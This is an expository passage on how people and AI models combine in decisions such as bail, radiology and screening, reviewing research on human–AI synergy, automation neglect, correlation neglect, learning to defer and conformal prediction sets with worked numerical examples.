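A judge can make two kinds of error: releasing someone who misses the hearing, or detaining someone who would have attended. The table gives the number of wrongful releases directly, and the score raised it by 10. The number of needless detentions is unknown in both arms. But let G be the number of people in each arm who would attend if released. Randomisation makes G the same in both arms, apart from chance, so the needless detentions are

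without the score: G − 580

with the score: G − 610

The difference is 30 for any value of G. The score therefore led to 10 more missed hearings and 30 fewer needless detentions. This improved decisions if a missed hearing is less than three times as bad as a needless detention. Someone who looked only at released defendants would have seen the share who missed a hearing rise from 17.1% to 17.6%, and might have concluded that the score made decisions worse.

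The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It also assumes that seeing scores in some cases doesn't change how a judge handles the rest. The second assumption is less certain, because a judge could gradually learn the logic behind the scores and apply it in cases without them.

The cancellation doesn't work for full automation. An algorithm acting alone might release 50 people whom the judges detained, and anywhere from none to all of them might miss their hearings. The data give only a range for the algorithm's errors, which is sometimes too wide to be useful. To get a single figure without further assumptions, a court would have to release some of those defendants and see who attended their hearings. In Dane County, the score did not significantly improve the judges' decisions about whether to require cash bail.

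## Who decides better: the model, the person or both together?

Psychologists compared experts' judgement with formulas long before machine learning. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed the available studies on whether simple counting could match a clinician at predicting, for example, whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or whether electroshock therapy would relieve a patient's depression. He found that formulas were seldom worse than experts and often much better.

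The earliest of those studies dates from the 1920s. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict who would violate parole in Illinois. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 facts, such as age, type of offence and whether he had held a job, and added up the scores. Two prison psychiatrists judged the same 1,000 men.

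| | Correct when predicting no violation | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The score had only a small lead, but it matched or beat the better psychiatrist on both measures. It also classified every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

Later reviews found much the same. Grove and colleagues (2000) compared formulas with experts on 136 predictions. According to Recht, formulas were better by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and experts were clearly better in under 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked at 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured the formula, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the expert. So experts at least matched the formula in roughly half of the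 comparisons, but they rarely did clearly better, and a formula costs far less to run.

### Why the best rule is a statistical one

Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition from the way Meehl set up the contest. The argument has five steps.

1. Someone scores each prediction p against the outcome y with a loss ℓ, and judges each forecaster by the average loss over all N cases.
2. Both sides see the same recorded facts x. Two people with identical records are then the same case as far as the contest is concerned, and must get the same prediction.
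3. The cases can therefore be sorted into groups with identical records. If q is the share of a group for whom y = 1, the group's average loss is

q × ℓ(p, 1) + (1 − q) × ℓ(p, 0)

4. The p that makes this smallest depends only on q and on the choice of loss. With squared error, the best p is q itself.
5. Nobody knows q for future cases. But if the future resembles the past, the rate in past cases is a good estimate of it.

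Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. A table that gives each a 30% risk has an average squared error of 0.21. An expert who gives half of them 10% and half 50%, on a hunch unrelated to the outcome, has an error of 0.25. If the forecasts must be yes or no, the table predicts "no" for everyone and is right about 70 prisoners. An expert who predicts "yes" for 30 prisoners on such a hunch is right about 58 on average.

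Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that once everyone agrees on the measure, the measure determines the best procedure. But the argument is about the best possible statistical rule, and an actual formula can perform much worse. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts define more than two million possible records, so almost every group of people with identical records would be empty, and a formula needs some shortcut, such as adding up the points. Recht also warns about missing data, uninformative facts, and rules that stay in use for decades after they have stopped working.

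The argument needs four conditions:

- There are only a few possible outcomes.
- Both sides have the same data, in a form a machine can read.
- Only average performance counts.
- The past resembles the future.

In Meehl's best-known example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict a night at home. There are still only two outcomes, so the first condition holds. The second fails because the table has no column for broken legs. Adding one wouldn't help much, since there may be no earlier Friday on which the professor had a broken leg.

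Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such things. His reply, which relied on the third condition, was to count how often they are right when they claim an exception. Suppose a table predicts "cinema" for 1,000 such Fridays and is right on 900 of them. On ten of the other 100, the professor has a broken leg and stays home. An observer who overrides the table only for broken legs is right 910 times. Suppose the observer also predicts that the professor will stay home on 50 other Fridays because the professor looks tired, but tiredness makes no difference and the professor goes out on 45 of them. The observer is then right only 870 times, fewer than the 900 from always following the table, even when the professor has a broken leg.

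This reply is convincing if every error matters equally, but weaker when one exception matters far more than the rest, or when the person affected cares about their own case rather than the average. Recht ends by defending some discretion on those grounds, and adds that too many mechanical rules can erode the skills of the people who follow them. Meehl also thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

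For decision support, the second condition matters most. A nurse on the ward sees things that the readmission score doesn't include, and the advisers at Georgia State seemed to draw on conversations that weren't in any database. Meehl's contest compared how well people and formulas predict from the same file, so it didn't test what happens when someone with extra information also gets the formula's answer.

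### What happens when people and models work together

A person and a model working together can succeed in two senses. *Augmentation* means that together they do better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that together they do better than either alone. A hospital that will keep its doctors regardless needs only augmentation, but one choosing between decision support and full automation needs to know whether the combination achieves synergy.

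*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for small samples. If one group averages 70% on a test and its scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the other group averages 75%. Dividing by the spread lets researchers pool results measured in different units, such as percentages, minutes and marks out of ten.

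On average, people and models together did better than people alone (g = 0.64). In the example, that would raise the average from 70% to about 76%. But the combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23), so the experimenters would, on average, have got better results by using only the stronger one.

Most of that research predates the spread of generative AI, which produces text or images. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported an update in *AutoAnalysis*. It uses AI agents to search for new studies, read them and extract the numbers. It covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier review.

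| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Combination against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The agreement between the two reviews is fairly impressive given how much the technology changed. But the second figure in the update comes from less than a tenth of its data, because few experimenters measured the AI on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may differ from the others. When they removed eight outlying experiments out of 54, the loss shrank to −0.20.

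Results also varied very widely around both averages. In the 2024 review, relative skill explained much of this variation. When people alone were better than the AI, combinations outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, combinations did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), though still much better than unaided people.

Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate the pattern. The participants, the screen layout and the AI's accuracy were the same in both.

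| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to trust their own judgment. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding who is right when they disagree with the AI.

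How the person and the AI divide the work may also matter. In nearly all the early experiments, the AI made the whole decision and a person then made it again. Only three assigned each side separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show a clear effect. The 2026 update, which had more studies, found that dividing the work was associated with greater augmentation and synergy. This fits the MASAI trial, where the software and the radiologists had partly separate tasks. The effect of explanations is less clear, since they made no significant difference in 2024 but were associated with greater augmentation in 2026.

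These comparisons are exploratory. Experiments that divide the labour may differ in other ways, such as using more experienced participants, and the update tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. Both reviews also showed signs that small studies reported larger gains over people alone, so the true gain may be somewhat lower. Using the higher of two measured scores as the baseline also slightly inflates the baseline, because chance affects both scores. Finally, most experiments measured average accuracy, but Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person could be worth including to catch a few very serious errors, even if the combination makes more errors overall.

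### Where a combination loses its advantage

If a person and a model agree, the final decision will usually be the answer they share. Any gain or loss then comes from the cases where they disagree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into an exact condition. Assuming that people never depart from an answer both sides gave, synergy requires two things:

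- When the person overrides the model, the person is right more than half the time.
- When the person gives way to the model, the model is right more than half the time.

The first condition makes the person and model together better than the model alone, and the second makes them better than the person alone. Meehl's reply about exceptions is essentially the first condition. The observer who noticed tiredness as well as broken legs overrode the model 60 times and was right 15 times, so the overrides did more harm than good.

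Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven medical studies in which doctors gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts of who was right in each case.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Disagreements where doctors kept their answer | How often they were right to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
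| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 87% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 41% |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 70% | 39% |
| Small bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 74% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 47% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 56% | 83% |

Synergy appeared only in the last three studies, which were also the three where doctors alone were at least slightly better than the AI. The 2024 review found the same pattern. In the spinal study, doctors sometimes departed from an answer that they and the AI had both given, so the simple conditions don't fully describe its results. That study also had only seven doctors and twelve X-rays.

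Campagner and colleagues describe the other four studies as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts seem to fit a different explanation better, that these doctors lost accuracy mainly by ignoring good advice. In all four studies, doctors kept their own answer in at least two thirds of their disagreements with the AI, and by far their most common mistake was keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right. In the knee study, they did this 238 times and abandoned a right answer for a wrong one only 21 times. Five of the seven studies simulated the AI, and doctors may respond differently to a tool they have used for months.

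### Radiologists with a better reader beside them

The most detailed experiment on this question is in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results), or both. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to the clinical history.

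Some of the radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the cases. The researchers could then compare how the same radiologist judged the same X-ray with and without the AI.

On its own, the AI ranked a patient with a condition above one without it 85% of the time, outperforming 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's output and a radiologist's would have reached 88%. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to them, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history, which only the radiologists had, improved it slightly.

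Radiologists did better when the AI gave a very low probability that a condition was present and worse when it gave a middling probability, and these effects offset each other in the average. A radiologist who used the AI's prediction correctly could not get worse on average in either group of cases, because they could always ignore it.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a simple model of how radiologists update their beliefs. In terms of odds, it is

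final odds = (own odds)^d × (AI factor)^b

where the AI factor is the amount by which the AI's output multiplies the odds. A person who weighs everything correctly has b = d = 1. The estimates were d = 0.88 and b = 0.26, so radiologists gave the AI's information far too little weight compared with their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on AI recommendations, also found it.

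Giving the AI's output too little weight can't explain why radiologists got worse, because someone who adjusts their judgement in the right direction, but not far enough, still improves. In the model that fitted best, radiologists also made a second error. They treated the AI's output as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came from the same X-ray.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out the best way to assign cases, allowing for the cost of radiologists' time. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's output, and few to a radiologist who does. If radiologists could learn to combine the AI's output with their own information properly, many more cases should go to the two together.

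### Counting the same evidence twice

A small example shows how an accurate AI can make a good reader worse. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The image has a shadow that makes pneumonia six times as likely in terms of odds. But the radiologist also knows from the notes that the patient has no cough or fever, which divides the odds by three. The correct odds are

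0.25 × 6 / 3 = 0.5

or a 33% risk. If the hospital treats anyone above 50%, the radiologist correctly decides not to treat.

Now the AI reports a 60% risk. That is also correct given what the AI has seen, because it noticed the shadow and knows nothing about the symptoms (0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or 60%). The radiologist has already counted the shadow, so the report adds nothing. But a radiologist who takes it for a second opinion will multiply by six again:

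0.5 × 6 = 3

The risk now seems to be 75%, and the patient gets unnecessary treatment. Neither the AI nor the radiologist had misread the image.

Economists call this *correlation neglect*. Giving the AI little weight offers some protection. With b = 0.26, the second factor of six shrinks to about 1.6, the estimated risk is 44%, and the decision is still right. But giving the AI little weight does harm when its output adds new information. Suppose another patient has a 20% risk and no other clues, and the radiologist overlooked the shadow. The correct risk given the AI's output is 60%, but a radiologist who gives it so little weight estimates only 28% and misses the case.

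Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, ask what follows for the choice between support and automation. In their model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity from a set of clues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. *Precision* measures how closely a set of clues pins the answer down. Let t be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, h that of the person's clues and a that of the AI's. The expected squared errors are

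person alone: 1 / (t + h)

AI alone: 1 / (t + a)

person with AI, ignoring the overlap: 1 / T + 2λa / T², where T = t + h + a

The term with λ is the penalty for counting shared clues twice. If t = h = 1 and the person already has 60% of the AI's clues, the errors are:

| Precision of the AI's clues | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring the overlap | Person with AI, allowing for the overlap |
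|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A person who ignores the overlap decides slightly worse with a weak AI than alone. When the AI is about as good as the person, the two together do better than either would alone. With a strong AI, the person still gains from the advice, but the AI would do better without the person. The results in the last column are never worse than those of either party alone, so in this model the case for automation comes entirely from the person's mistake of ignoring the overlap.

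The AI alone beats the person with the AI once a exceeds the *automation threshold*:

[ h − 2λt + √( (h − 2λt)² + 8λh(t + h) ) ] / 4λ

With the same numbers, the threshold is 1.21, so an AI whose clues are at least 21% more precise than the person's should decide alone. If the overlap were 20% instead of 60%, the threshold would be 3.11. Above 75% overlap, the more accurate of the two should always decide alone.

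Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually does better if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This assumes the overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves. They argue that it will if the AI draws more and more clues from the same pool, such as medical records, but acknowledge that the overlap can change if the AI gets new kinds of data or people change what they attend to. A developer could also deliberately reduce the overlap by training a model to predict what doctors miss, which might help a team more than making the model more accurate on what doctors already see.

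The follow-up *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models people who distrust the AI as well as ignore the overlap. It applies the model to 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. GPT-4o alone still did better than workers who used it. With Llama, working together and leaving the task to the AI were about equally good.

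Kong and colleagues calculate that workers would have gained another 2.6 points if they had trusted GPT-4o the right amount, but almost nothing if they had done the same with Llama. The data measured trust well, but there was too little overlap to show much about whether workers noticed it. Both AI models date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. Under the theory, today's models would fall even further into the region where the AI does better alone on questions like these, unless people have learned to use them better.

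### How far the experiments assume the answer

Researchers can compare a person, a model and the two together only on cases whose right answer they know. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that synergy can therefore be measured only afterwards, so a doctor can't use it to decide whose judgment to trust about the current patient. They add that the usual definitions don't address whether synergy would last if the cases, the model or people's habits changed.

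Requiring known answers also limits which decisions the experiments cover. A study of lending could use only applicants who got a loan, whose references the loan officers had already checked. A study that measures illness by health spending would mark a nurse wrong for recognising a sick patient who lives far from a clinic and so spends little on care. Both studies would make the model look better, and the person worse, than they are.

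Labels can also favour people. In the radiology experiment, the right answer was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists who had seen both the X-ray and the clinical history. Radiologists who saw the same history would probably agree with that panel more often, even when the panel was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's access to the history made the test harder for the AI. They tried several other ways of setting the right answer and got similar results, but all of them relied on radiologists' opinions. Many chest conditions have no definitive test.

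The typical experiment also meets most of Recht's conditions by design. It offers a few possible answers, shows people and the model the same text or image, scores average performance, and draws the test cases from the same source as the training cases. Broken-leg cases, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the model lacks, hardly ever occur. Such an experiment can show that people add little when they have no extra information, but the result may not hold in a hospital ward or a courtroom.

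Liu, Lai and Tan argued in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) that the standard experimental set-up limits what people can contribute, because it never tests the model on the unfamiliar cases where it does badly. They ran randomised experiments on three tasks, using both familiar cases and cases from a different distribution. The results differed clearly between the two, with the model's lead over people who used it generally smaller on unfamiliar cases.

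If the model's lead over people working with it only shrinks, there is no synergy yet, and the lead can shrink because the model gets worse without people getting any better. Even if people with the model do better on unfamiliar cases, the choice between them and the model alone depends on how common those cases are and how much harm an error in them does. Suppose a model is right on 85% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while people with the model are right on 80% and 65%. If all errors count equally, the model should decide alone unless more than half of the cases are unfamiliar. If an error in an unfamiliar case does ten times as much harm, it is better to keep the person once more than about 9% of cases are unfamiliar. An experiment with only familiar cases would show a five-point advantage for automation however harmful errors in unfamiliar cases are.

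## How should a model be built when a person decides?

Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible on its own, even when a person will make the decision. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) argues that the most accurate model is not always the most useful adviser.

Suppose a doctor has 100 X-rays to read, 80 routine and 20 subtle, and can get help from one of two models:

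| | Right on the 80 routine | Right on the 20 subtle | Total alone | Total if the doctor reads the routine ones and follows the model on the subtle ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 80 | 8 | 88 | |
| Model A | 80 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Model B | 60 | 18 | 78 | 98 |

Model A is more accurate, but 80 of its 90 correct answers are for X-rays that the doctor also reads correctly. Model B is less accurate than the doctor overall, but it is more useful than model A because it is right where the doctor tends to be wrong. The benefit depends on the doctor recognising which X-rays are subtle. A doctor who followed model B on every X-ray would get only 78 right. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that a rule for combining two opinions generally can't achieve synergy if it uses only each side's overall accuracy.

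Bansal and colleagues' own argument is about effort. In their set-up, a person either accepts the model's answer or works the case out alone. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs β, working the case out costs λ, and the person is right with probability a. Accepting is the better choice when the model's confidence is at least

a − λ / (1 + β)

Suppose the person is never wrong, a correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake loses 1 point, and working out a case uses up 0.5 points. The person should then accept the model's answer only when its confidence is above 75%. Raising the model's confidence from 55% to 70% on some group of cases achieves nothing, because the person will still work them out. Raising it from 70% to 80% saves that work. Training could therefore sacrifice accuracy on cases the person will handle anyway.

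Bansal and colleagues trained two types of model to maximise this payoff on four real datasets about lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They had no participants and assumed a perfect person. The payoff rose in six of the eight comparisons when they calculated it from the models' probabilities, but fell in all eight when they counted actual right and wrong answers. On reoffending and one of the lending datasets, it ended at 0.5, which is what a perfect person earns by working out every case. The training had apparently produced models whose confidence was too low for anyone to use them. The argument is sound, but this way of applying it failed on these four datasets.

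### Learning to defer

A person often can't tell which cases to leave to the model, so developers can build that choice into the system. In an older method, rejection learning, the model declines any case it is unsure about. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected in *Predict Responsibly* that this ignores how well the person will do on the declined cases. For example, a model may be poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, but it should still answer if the doctor is even worse.

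Their alternative, *learning to defer*, minimises the loss of the whole system:

E[ (1 − r(x)) ℓ(y, m(x)) + r(x) ℓ(y, h(x)) ]

Here m(x) is the model's answer and h(x) is the person's, which may also draw on information missing from x. The function r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model keeps it, so only one of the two losses counts for each case. Among cases with the same x, the average loss is E[ℓ(y, m(x)) | x] if the model answers and E[ℓ(y, h(x)) | x] if the person does. The total is smallest when every case goes to whichever side has the lower expected loss, so the system should defer when

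E[ℓ(y, h(x)) | x] < E[ℓ(y, m(x)) | x]

If all errors are equally bad, this means comparing error rates. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays of three types:

| Type of case | Number | Model's error rate | Doctor's error rate | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 700 | 3% | 6% | Model |
| Patient has had chest surgery | 200 | 30% | 10% | Doctor |
| Very faint signs | 100 | 35% | 45% | Model |

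The model alone would make 116 errors and the doctor alone 107. Rejection learning would send the doctor both types of case on which the model has low confidence, and would result in 86 errors. Learning to defer would result in 76, because the model would still decide the cases with faint signs.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) also counts the person's time as part of the loss. If the time a doctor spends on a case counts as a quarter of an error, the doctor's expected loss on the surgery patients rises from 0.10 to 0.35. The model's is 0.30, so the model should keep every case.

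Minimising the system's loss directly is hard because r(x) jumps between 0 and 1, while training works by small adjustments. Mozannar and Sontag instead treat "defer" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the system for putting probability on the right answer and, wherever the person was right, for putting some on "defer" too. If the person is right with probability q and answer k is correct with probability p_k, the best outputs are

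q / (1 + q) for "defer", and p_k / (1 + q) for answer k

For the surgery patients, q is 0.9 and the model's best answer has a probability of 0.7. The outputs are 47% for "defer" and 37% for that answer, so the system defers. Both outputs have the same denominator, so picking the largest output always gives the same decision as the rule above.

Training both parts together also lets a simple model concentrate on cases the person finds hard. In simulations where the expert was good at one of two groups of cases, joint training was about 6 percentage points more accurate than training a model first and then comparing its confidence with the expert's.

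A system that combines a model and a person can be less fair than either alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag abusive tweets and compared how often they wrongly flagged tweets written in African-American English with how often they wrongly flagged other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for a classifier alone and 3 for a simulated person, but 45 for a system that compared their confidence to decide when to defer to the person. Developers therefore need to check the whole system for bias as well as its parts.

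### Deferral in medical imaging

A deferring system fully automates the cases it keeps and usually gives the person no advice on the rest. Hospitals often can't retrain the models they buy, so Google researchers designed CoDoC to add deferral to a finished model. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that CoDoC learns from the model's confidence score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis for each past case. It doesn't need the images. For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right. The model typically keeps cases with very high or very low scores, and clinicians get those in between.

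On old records from UK breast screening, CoDoC would have reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and clinicians would have read only a third as many cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) also reports a setting that favours finding cancers. With that setting, CoDoC would have caught 71.0% of cancers, compared with 67.6% for the usual two readers, but correctly cleared 95.1% of healthy women instead of 96.1%. Among the 25,856 women in the test, 414 of whom had cancer, that means about 14 more cancers found and roughly 250 more healthy women called back. The paper counts the lower clearance rate as no worse because its statistical test allowed a margin of five percentage points, but people running a screening programme might disagree.

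In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC improved results with three of five commercial models. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule using confidence scores could have improved much on the other two. All these results come from historical records, in which clinicians read the images as part of the ordinary mix of cases. They might do better or worse if they read only the cases where the model's predictions were uncertain.

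Later work has applied the idea to other diseases and tested it against more realistic readers. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a 2025 system that follows CoDoC's approach to grade liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at early scarring. The system would have needed a radiologist for only 8% to 26% of patients.

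Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, note that researchers usually simulate the human readers. They used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Ordinary deferral, in which either the model or a radiologist decides alone, was no better than the model alone, at 92.0% accuracy. Adding a third option, sending the case to a radiologist together with the model's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist. Radiologists who always saw the output reached 92.3%.

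This gain is large, but it comes from a small dataset and needs to be replicated. Sun and colleagues tried many versions and reported the best, and they had to treat the radiologists as a single reader because different people had read different images. The result is also hard to reconcile with Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that few cases should go to a radiologist who sees the model's output. One of the best versions ignored the image and chose who should answer from the name of the condition alone. If that holds up, a hospital could get much of the benefit from a short written list of conditions to leave to the model.

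### Short lists that contain the right answer

With a *prediction set*, the model helps on every case by giving the person a short list of possible answers to pick from. Developers can use conformal prediction to control how often the list contains the right answer.

Suppose developers want a model to give doctors a list of possible diagnoses, and they want 90% of lists to contain the right one. They set aside, say, 99 cases that the model hasn't trained on. They score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. Then they take the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.85, the list for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.85, meaning a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives pneumonia 50%, heart failure 30% and four other diagnoses 5% each, the doctor sees only the first two.

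This works because a new case from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order of scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with n cases set aside and an allowed miss rate of α,

1 − α ≤ P(right answer is on the list) ≤ 1 − α + 1 / (n + 1)

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, although its lists will be long. It depends on new cases coming from the same distribution as the ones set aside, so a change of hospital or patients can break it. It also holds only on average across all patients. If 5% of patients have a rare disease and their lists include it just 40% of the time, the overall rate is still 90% as long as the other patients' lists include the correct diagnosis about 93% of the time.

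Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, require the person to choose from the list. The person then doesn't have to judge when to trust the model, and their accuracy is

P(right answer is on the list) × P(person picks it, given that it is there)

A shorter list of possible answers makes the choice easier but omits the right answer more often. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time unaided. If a list contains the right answer 95% of the time, and the doctor then picks it 85% of the time, accuracy rises to 81%. A shorter list might contain the right answer 80% of the time, and the doctor might then pick it 95% of the time, which gives an accuracy of only 76%. Straitouri and colleagues estimate the best length from records of which answers the person tends to confuse. In their simulations with real data, this cut people's errors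 by about 80%.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, ran an experiment with 2,751 people and found that those who had to choose from a list did better than those who could ignore it. This is among the better evidence that restricting people can help, at least on average and on tasks with clear answers. The restriction still seems risky, since a doctor who recognises a diagnosis that isn't on the list can't give it.

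Even if a tool improves average accuracy, it can cause errors that the doctor would have avoided alone. In the example with 95% coverage, five patients in every 100 have a diagnosis that isn't on the list. If the doctor would have diagnosed three of them correctly unaided, the tool causes three errors while preventing 14 others. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) develops a way to keep the rate of such errors below a chosen limit, but finds that stricter limits reduce accuracy. The 2022 paper notes that experts should still be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances, but they would have to recognise those circumstances.

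Prediction sets are most useful when there are many possible answers. For a yes-or-no decision such as bail, a set with one answer leaves the judge no choice and a set with both gives no help, so the method amounts to deferral.

### Which help suits which person

A list or a recommendation may help one doctor and distract another. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Modiste, a tool that learns which form of help suits each user. For each case, it chooses among options such as no help, a model's answer or the consensus of several experts. It then checks whether the person was right and updates its estimate of that person's error rate with that form of help on similar cases. It mostly picks the option with the lowest estimated error, but gives some preference to options it has tried less often.

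Bhatt and colleagues tested the tool in simulations and with 80 people, who classified images or answered questions on subjects including biology and elementary mathematics. Personalising the help was useful when the best form varied with the person and the case. When it didn't, the tool did about as well as always giving the single best form.

To learn which form of help suits a user, a tool with three forms of help, five kinds of case and ten tries of each combination needs 150 decisions from that person, some of them made with unsuitable help. The tool must also be given the right answer soon after each decision. This is easy in a quiz, but a judge may wait years to find out whether someone reoffends.

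In theory, a machine may be slow to learn how best to advise a person who has private information. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) study this problem in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*. If the machine and the person see the same information and know each other's possible strategies, the machine can evaluate many ways of advising from a single decision, so the experience it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of ways. Going from 10 to 1,000 ways multiplies it by about 3. If the person has private information, the machine may have to try each way in turn, and the same increase multiplies the experience needed by about 100. This is a worst case, and Bordt and von Luxburg also describe conditions that make learning much faster. But private information, such as what a nurse sees at the bedside, is also one of the main reasons for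 having a person decide.

### Cues for reasoning instead of an answer

All these methods assume that the case has a right answer for the model to predict. But doctors treating sepsis have to balance intravenous fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure and drugs that remove excess fluid, and often nobody can say even afterwards which plan was best. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) suggest that tools for such decisions should offer separate pieces of information that help doctors think. They note that models tend to be most accurate on straightforward cases, where experienced doctors need them least.

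The researchers built eight kinds of cue, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors did for similar patients, and a recommended plan. On one screen, a doctor could select a plan and see the patient's predicted risk of needing a second drug. The researchers interviewed and observed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 doctors to think aloud as they used the tools on difficult cases.

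Some cues helped physicians resolve contradictory information, and others led them to consider alternatives. Physicians valued a cue when it gave them new information relevant to the decision they were making at that moment. The study shows how such tools affect thinking, but it didn't test whether patients do better. Some cues require models that are harder to build than a plain risk score. For example, predicting risk under a selected plan means estimating the effect of an action, which is vulnerable to the confounding that Schulam and Saria describe.

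### What these methods assume in turn

Learning to defer needs records of what people decided on cases whose right answers are known, and many organisations don't have them. Mozannar and Sontag describe a partial remedy, in which people answer a fraction of the cases and a model trained on those answers predicts when people would err on the rest. Even this is impossible with court records without further assumptions, because the court's decision affects which outcomes are observed.

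Pooling several people's records gives more data but can lead a system to assign cases wrongly. If one doctor errs on 2% of some type of case and another on 18%, their pooled error rate is 10%. A system whose model errs on 6% would let the model decide all these cases, although it should send them to the first doctor whenever that doctor is on duty.

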